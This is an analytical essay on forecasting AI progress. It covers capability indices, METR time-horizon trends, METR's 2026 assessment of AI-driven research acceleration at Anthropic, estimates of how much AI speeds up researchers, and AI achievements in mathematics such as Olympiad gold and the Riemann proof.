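This experiment contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less directly than it seems to. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change in their reconstruction. It also used small models, which can't learn much and so benefit more from carefully chosen text. Large models can also learn from lower-quality text, and developers who filter too strictly run out of text and have to repeat it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most of the older web collections were within a factor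 of three of one another.

According to the podcast, the 3.7 also leaves out part of the value of better model design, because many changes matter mainly for keeping large training runs from failing.

Better data probably explains a large part of the progress since 2019, though its exact share at the frontier is unknown. Developers improve a collection of data through many small advances, adding one filter or new source after another. Greenblatt pointed out that AI systems could test such changes automatically, so this kind of progress might speed up as AI takes over more research. But most of the collections in the experiment came from the same archive of the web, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed archive.

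### How often other technologies jumped

AI has had few large advances, so forecasters also look at how other technologies improved. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that most of its economic value comes from many small improvements. He thinks people should expect the same of AI unless they have specific evidence that it is different. Yudkowsky replied in the debate that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the moon. In 2019 Hanson added that citations are spread across papers in much the same way in every academic field, which suggests that AI research is no lumpier than other research.

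Citations also give some support to the opposite view, because a few papers in every field receive a large share of them. If the value of research is similarly concentrated, a few large advances could account for much of the progress.

Samuel Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965) is one of the most detailed studies of small improvements. Hollander traced why the cost of making rayon fell at several DuPont plants and classed the technical changes as major or minor by how difficult they had been to develop. At most of the plants, the minor changes together reduced costs more than the major ones did. METR's finding about easy ideas in the speedrun is similar. But Hollander also thought that minor changes depend on earlier major ones and would eventually run out without another major change. The long series of refinements to the transformer could be an example.

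AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. In 2020 it reported ten clear jumps of more than a century and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The largest included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, their results overstate how common jumps are, though they still show that very large ones happen.

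Whether a technology jumped can depend on the measure. AI Impacts estimated that nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by the equivalent of several thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Energy per dollar showed no clear jump at first, because the early bombs were so expensive. A new AI method could likewise greatly raise the score on one benchmark while barely changing the cost of useful work.

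A forecaster can allow for both small advances and breakthroughs, but should be careful about averaging them. Suppose small advances double efficiency every year, and each year also has a 10% chance of a breakthrough that multiplies it by another ten. Over five years, there is a 59% chance of no breakthrough and a 32-fold gain, and a 41% chance of at least one breakthrough and a gain of 320-fold or more. A forecast based on the long-run average of about 2.5-fold a year would give a 100-fold gain, which is about three times too high in the first case and at least three times too low in the second.

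## Testing whether overall progress has sped up

A forecaster who can't add up separate advances can still measure their combined effect. If the best models improve in a straight line on some scale, and the line then becomes steeper, overall progress has sped up, whatever mixture of large and small advances caused it. Forecasters mostly use two scales for this. A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number, and a time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete.

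### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 benchmarks in it. A plain average of the scores would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models take all of them. Epoch AI instead assumes that each model has a level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty:

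expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of s that best reproduce all the known scores. If one model was scored only on one benchmark and a second model only on another, the two can then be compared through other models that were scored on both benchmarks.

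A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 1, a model one unit better should score 73%, one three units better 95%, and one four units better 98%. The first unit adds 23 percentage points, but the fourth adds only 3, which is hard to tell from noise. A benchmark is called saturated when models score this high. An index that combines benchmarks can still track progress after one saturates, but only if people keep writing harder ones.

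Small differences on the ECI mean little. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. That gap equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The overall score also hides differences between subjects. On Lee's separate subject scores, GPT-6 Astra had a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering, which matters more directly for automating AI research.

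### How a time horizon works

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection. An AI agent then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures difficulty in human working time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

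METR's first chart, in March 2025, showed the frontier horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, which is roughly the 40-hour milestone that one of Field and colleagues' interviewees had expected around spring 2027.

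The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their absolute length. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but always changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that doubles every horizon raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

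### Small gains in reliability

A model can suddenly become able to do long tasks even though its underlying ability has improved steadily. Suppose a task has 200 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes on different steps are independent. The chance of finishing is then the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the 200th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 200 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
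|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 37% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 |

Between the top and bottom rows, per-step reliability rises by less than one percentage point, yet the system goes from nearly always failing the 200-step task to usually succeeding. This could happen with the error rate halving every few months, as it had for years, but a company that tried to hand over the task might well assume that somebody had made a breakthrough. In this model, the time horizon doubles whenever the error rate halves.

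Real work is easier in one way, because an agent can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. Fixing half of its mistakes has the same effect as halving its error rate. Real work can also be harder, because a misunderstanding at the start may spoil every later step.

As the table shows, steady progress on a single long task looks like a long period of failure followed by a leap. A forecaster should therefore test for acceleration on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line, such as the logarithm of the time horizon, and treat a leap on one task as a possible threshold effect.

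### What the scores leave out

Both measures depend mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. Developers train models on such tasks too, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Scores can therefore rise faster than usefulness, either because developers tune their models to the tests or because clearly defined tasks are easier to learn.

METR tried to correct for this in November by adding longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave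 six models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between models' time horizons on benchmarks and in real work is enormous. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own work. OpenAI's appear in the November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam used each model's ECI score to estimate its horizon on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For September, Naam estimated that the frontier benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which must therefore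 have been about 12 minutes.

Part of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. If 15% of the requests in an office are impossible or too vague to complete, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon will be very short however capable it is. Naam also had to convert ECI scores into horizons, which adds more error.

For a test of acceleration, the size of the gap between benchmark results and real work matters less than whether it is growing. If performance on real work always lags the benchmarks by the same factor, both improve at the same rate. METR's original study found something like this, since models did worse on messy tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam thinks that has changed, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks would predict. Four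 months of data from one company aren't enough to establish this, but the same figures a year from now would help a forecaster a good deal.

### Telling a jump from a change of slope

Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, and one new method then adds 5 points at once.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 105 | 115 | 120 | 125 |

The index rose by 5 points every six months both before and after the jump, so the method brought every later score forward by six months without changing the pace. Measuring only from month 6 to month 18 would suggest that progress had sped up by 50%, because the 15-point rise over that period includes the jump. If the slope had increased, the lead over the old trend would keep growing, which would make a much larger difference to a long-range forecast.

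To test whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress since 2023 and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. This guards against choosing a curve just because it bends to match every point. Three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models.

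So a method can change the rate of progress as well as the level of performance, as reinforcement learning on chains of thought apparently did by giving developers something new to scale up. But Epoch AI chose the dividing line between the two groups of models in hindsight, and a forecaster in late 2024 would have had only a few reasoning models from which to estimate a trend.

Todd warns that a single impressive model may also reflect an unusually large training run, which the developer can't keep repeating at the same rate. A slope test on scores alone can't distinguish faster research from faster spending. That also requires data on how quickly compute was growing, which companies rarely publish.

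### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time workers checked this from inside Anthropic over the eleven weeks from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that the estimate is uncertain and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

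The public part of the evidence is a slope test on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4x |

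A 1.9x speedup would mean that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old pace. The confidence interval covers only the scatter in the data under the main analysis. The range across analyses extends lower, to 1.1x, which would hardly be an acceleration.

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with their models would be misleading. A forecaster interested in the whole field should still give the 1.4x considerable weight, since Anthropic is one company and METR has not examined the others in the same way.

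Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. When the unreleased models are added, the points keep moving further from the old trend line, and the estimate rises from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Outsiders may therefore detect a change of slope months after people inside the AI companies do.

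METR's time horizon provides little independent support for the 2x figure. Its doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, so the pace has also nearly doubled, but most of that change came before October 2025. The researcher who proposed the 40-hour milestone in the summer of 2025 was already assuming a doubling every four months. If the whole field had doubled its pace since then, one might expect a doubling time of about two months by now. A recent speedup might not show up yet, though, because a trend line fitted to several years of models changes slowly and METR can test few of the models that companies haven't released.

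Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so the full version probably would not have settled the argument, though it might have moved readers in either direction.

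METR also disclosed that it took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the models for the work, and that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR said that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities partway through the process. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

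The estimate still has some value. METR had better access than any earlier outside evaluator is known to have had, and Mowshowitz points out that the result surprised people there. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. A group that reports more acceleration than it expected is somewhat more believable than one whose result matches its expectations. But the public has to trust METR's judgement for the central claim, and a forecaster should use a wide range, perhaps 1.2x to 2.5x for Anthropic, instead of a single figure of 2x.

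### AI research done by AI

Forecasters need to know the cause of an acceleration almost as much as its size. An acceleration caused by a larger budget ends when the budget stops growing, but one caused by AI could sustain itself, since better models would do better research. This is why Korinek singled out advances that automate AI research.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%. It describes this figure as very uncertain, and its reasons for it are redacted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% guess means that Anthropic is moving at 2.0 times its old pace and would be moving at 1.2 times without AI, so AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7.

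Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

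In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its models were scoring too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further gains. The version of the report that METR read in private was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said Anthropic might already have passed that figure. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

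In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. The episode shows how hard it is to tell when a round-number threshold has been crossed, because no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. For a forecast, the rise over the year matters far more than the date of the crossing.

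### Activity, speed and judgement

Companies more often publish figures on how busy their researchers are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In every model, a researcher's total output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is a large one, since an AI system can easily write 200 lines where a person would write 50.

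Surveys have problems too. When METR (2026) asked technical workers about AI tools, the median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may do extra tasks because AI makes them quick, and such tasks are usually worth less. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and one missing answer that Anthropic had counted as negative.

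Experiments would be better evidence, but they are becoming harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful. METR had earlier compared developers' work with and without AI. METR (2026) found in February that developers in a repeat of the study had held back many of the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

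All of these figures mainly concern carrying out research. The commenter who disagreed with Greenblatt under Newman's essay thought that judgement about which experiments to run was scarcer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly by giving AI models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

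This seriously challenges the view that AI can only do the legwork. If the trend held throughout, the best model of December 2025 was only about a third as efficient as the best human attempt, so AI passed the experts within a year. The result seems to conflict with METR's finding that models could not design a useful evaluation. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In *TasteVal*, the researchers had set the question and an experiment could show who was right, while designing a useful evaluation requires judging which question is worth asking. METR found the same division inside Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

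### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be helping researchers perhaps tenfold. The estimate depends on several assumptions, and changing any of them would change it.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from software. Suppose compute and software each contributed one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two to four would require three units from software, triple its old rate. If software had instead contributed two units and compute one, doubling the total from three to six would require five units from software, or 2.5 times its old rate. These two cases give Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

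The range depends on how fast software was improving before. With compute growing fivefold a year, software that had been improving tenfold a year would have to progress 2.7 times as fast as before, and software that had been improving threefold a year would have to progress 3.5 times as fast. If compute growth had also accelerated, software would account for less of the speedup, but METR ruled out faster compute growth at Anthropic.

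Researchers also need compute for experiments, so faster researchers don't make software progress faster in the same proportion. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experimental compute)

If compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise ninefold to triple the pace of software progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it, Cotra assumes software progress is 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

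Giving labour and compute equal weight is convenient, but there is little evidence for it. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, tripling output would take 4.8 times as much labour. With the weights reversed, it would take 39 times as much. An increase that large is hard to believe of 2026, so a tripling would suggest that something other than labour was responsible. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. If researchers have to wait for a fixed number of large experiments, no amount of labour would triple output.

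Finally, ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A faster pace uses them up faster, so AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Suppose total research input (labour and compute together) had to double every year to sustain the old rate of software progress. At 2.5 times that rate, it would have to grow 5.7-fold a year. Labour would start at 6.3 times its normal level and need to reach 10.5 times after three months and about 18 times after six. Cotra settles on perhaps 10 times and says substantially more or less is plausible. Without this effect, the range stays at 4 to 9 times.

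METR's uncertainty about the pace of progress matters at least as much. The table uses Cotra's equal weights for labour and compute, and doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find. The lower figure in each range applies if software used to supply two-thirds of progress, and the higher figure applies if it supplied half.

| Overall acceleration caused by AI | Software progress | Research labour |
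|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.45x to 1.6x | 2.1x to 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.6x to 1.8x | 2.6x to 3.2x |
| 1.9x | 2.35x to 2.8x | 5.5x to 7.8x |
| 2x | 2.5x to 3x | 6.3x to 9x |
| 3x | 4x to 5x | 16x to 25x |

If AI causes only 80% of a doubling, the required gain is much smaller. Without AI, overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and software progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. AI then has to raise software progress from there to 2.5 or 3 times its old pace. That is roughly a doubling, which needs about four times as much labour.

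Better judgement would lower it further. If AI chooses experiments so well that each unit of compute yields as much as 2.3 units did before, as *TasteVal* suggests for its eight tasks, the effect in the formula is the same as 2.3 times the compute. Tripling research output would then take about 3.9 times as much labour instead of 9. AI would still be helping as much as Cotra supposes, but part of the help would come from better experiments rather than faster work.

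Tenfold labour means that researchers read, think, talk and type ten times as fast, not that each one has a team of ten. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold gain as one where a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have no AI and employees who do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. When Anthropic suggested a fourfold gain in April 2026, Redwood thought it very unlikely.

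Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from the internal models, close to the calculated tenfold. This is weak support, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and METR had already found faults with a survey at the same company. Estimates in this area range from under twofold to twelvefold, and they measure different things at different dates. A fourfold gain by late 2026 fits most of the evidence reasonably well. A tenfold gain requires METR's central estimate to be right and most of Cotra's assumptions to hold.

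### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Cotra warns in her subtitle that if acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better models would help researchers build the next models faster, so each round would take less time than the one before. That would happen only if the speedup from each improvement outweighed the added difficulty of the next.

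Suppose every doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as much AI research labour, while its compute for experiments stays fixed. Under Cotra's formula, research output rises by √2, or about 1.4 times. If each doubling needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, it will take 15% less time, and progress will keep speeding up. If each needs 1.6 times as much, it will take 13% longer, and progress will slow down even though AI is doing more of the work. Whether progress explodes or slows may therefore depend on how much more research each doubling needs than the last, which nobody outside the companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, can measure well.

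Limits on compute are the main reason to expect the acceleration to fade. Suppose 30% of a research project is time spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. The project then finishes only 2.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would finish it only 3.3 times as fast unless somebody shortened the experiments. New methods have to work on large models, and large training runs take weeks no matter who designs them.

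OpenAI reports in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers write more code and run more experiments. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than either, because research has many possible bottlenecks. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

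The nanoGPT speedrun is a small example of problems getting harder, since after the early records each further 1% gain took far more work. But that trend would have been a poor basis for predicting Brunborg's sixfold cut, which came next.

On the other side, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Unfortunately, the analysis behind that finding is redacted, even though it bears on the central question in the dispute. The *TasteVal* result also weakens the argument from compute, because if AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments, a fixed supply of chips will support more and more research. There must be a limit to this, since some experiments would still have to be run even if AI chose them perfectly.

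Specialists who have discussed the question at length still disagree. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop about automating AI research. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation and very rapid progress are coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

A single year at twice the old pace fits either view, but the two views predict different results for the following year. If the acceleration is compounding, the same test in late 2027 should show progress at well over twice the old pace. If compute or harder problems are limiting the acceleration, the figure should stay near 2x or fall, even while measures of activity such as lines of code keep rising. Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report, and they could write down now how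 each result would change their forecasts.

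## Judging what AI achieves in mathematics and science

Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind METR's estimate, but anyone with enough computing power can check the Riemann proof. Companies often publish what their AI systems achieve while keeping the methods secret, so forecasters rely heavily on achievements. A correct proof shows that an ability exists. How much it should change a forecaster's timeline depends on how unlikely the proof seemed beforehand and on what else the same system can do.

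In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them, and two of its developers later shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold 2 could only predict protein structures, so this major achievement was weak evidence about when AI would do a lawyer's or an engineer's job.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a good test case because several people forecast the result years ahead. Each July, some of the world's best school mathematicians have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems worth seven points each.

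In November 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his own estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the eventual outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

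AI systems came within a point of gold in 2024 and reached it in 2025.

| | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | An unreleased OpenAI model; Google's Gemini Deep Think |
| Score out of 42 | 28 together | 35 each |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 |
| Input | Formal code, which people translated from the problems | The problems in ordinary language |
| Time | Up to three days for one problem | The same as human contestants |

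Yudkowsky won, and Christiano confirmed it, but the wording of their bet mattered. They had borrowed most of their conditions from an existing challenge, which required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky had rejected that requirement in advance because it had nothing to do with what AI could do, and neither winning system would have met it. Christiano also had to clarify, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year.

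Christiano's other forecast held up. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. In 2024 AlphaProof did solve problem 6, which only five contestants solved. But Christiano knew that some hard algebra problems are easy for machines, so his rules counted problem 3 as the hardest if it was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed on problem 3. In 2025 both gold-level systems failed on problem 6, which was combinatorics.

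Christiano had also written that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.) This doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he considered gold twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Combined with his 8% probability of gold, these numbers imply a 13% chance of gold in the first case and 6% in the second. They also imply that four contests without gold would have lowered his 25% only to about 24%. He planned a somewhat smaller update if AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. This is what happened, so his plan implied a new probability between 30% and 40%.

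Christiano said Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit for giving the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. An observer who had trusted them equally might now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Christiano later thought this was too large an update because neither man had studied the question carefully, and one commenter proposed a factor of about 1.05 instead. Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16%, so he also thought gold was unlikely, unless his true figure was far above that minimum.

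The superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43, and had given the results on three other AI benchmarks chances of only 7% to 20%. One miss could be bad luck, but four in the same direction suggest that they underestimated how fast AI would improve. The experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

Christiano had put the chance of a bronze or silver medal at about 20% and said that such a result would not change his mind about powerful AI. Not changing his mind was reasonable for a forecast about 2040, but the 2024 result was strong evidence about the next Olympiad, since the systems had fallen one point short of gold.

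None of these forecasts addressed whether the winning system would be general. A former Olympiad medallist pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that a program built for certain types of problem might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper without being able to do hard combinatorics. The 2024 systems were specialized in roughly this way, while the 2025 systems were language models that worked in English. That change is more informative for forecasting AGI than the seven extra points.

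### From exam problems to open ones

School contests use problems that somebody has already solved. In May 2026, however, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved an open problem by disproving a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people improved on the result within weeks.

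OpenAI followed this with solutions to ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that each solution cost under $2,000 by the company's account, but that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many problems it had tried without success. If it tried 100 in total, the success rate was 10% and each solution cost up to $20,000 once failed attempts are counted.

At the end of August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) still judged in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI was nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI released 372 results in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science.

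Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who had thought about the conjecture for 20 years, recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years.

The proof needed a new idea. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She found that the AI's proof relied on a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information that the AI had built recursively, rather than on either of the codes experts normally use. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed another AI to read it. People probably did little to steer the argument, since Aaronson reported that hardly anybody understood any of the new proofs when they came out.

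A new algorithm disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis later in October. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the goal is to set n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Earlier algorithms had reduced the base from 2 to about 1.3, but according to the hypothesis, no algorithm could reduce it below some fixed number greater than 1. The new algorithm beats every base above 1 once n is large enough.

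*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input. The result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI also refuted. Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People could therefore grasp the idea quickly once they had seen it. They may have missed it partly because many believed the hypothesis and had little reason to look for such an algorithm.

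Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP and VNP are different on the same day in November. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and researchers had treated it as a warm-up for that problem since the 1970s. Achievements that rivals can match so quickly are unlikely to depend on one laboratory's secret method.

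### How much of the Riemann proof was Claude's

People steered the Riemann proof much more. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in an easier setting, then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

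The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. This is a good argument that AGI has not arrived, but a weaker one for a long timeline, because Claude had found the 3-SAT algorithm a month earlier without such guidance.

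Nobody can yet say what kind of idea the Riemann proof needed. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". If the proof turns out to be a clever combination of known techniques, it is mainly evidence of persistence and breadth. It would be better evidence that AI can do the most creative parts of research, as people see them, if it relied on a deep new concept.

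The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was less sudden than forecasts of 2035 made it seem. The hypothesis is that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros lay less than 1/2 from the line. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proportion known to lie on it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but the company did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. An AI then proved that all these zeros lay within 3/8 of the line. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls citing this result at dinner the evening before Alpöge's announcement, when someone suggested that a full proof was still several years away.

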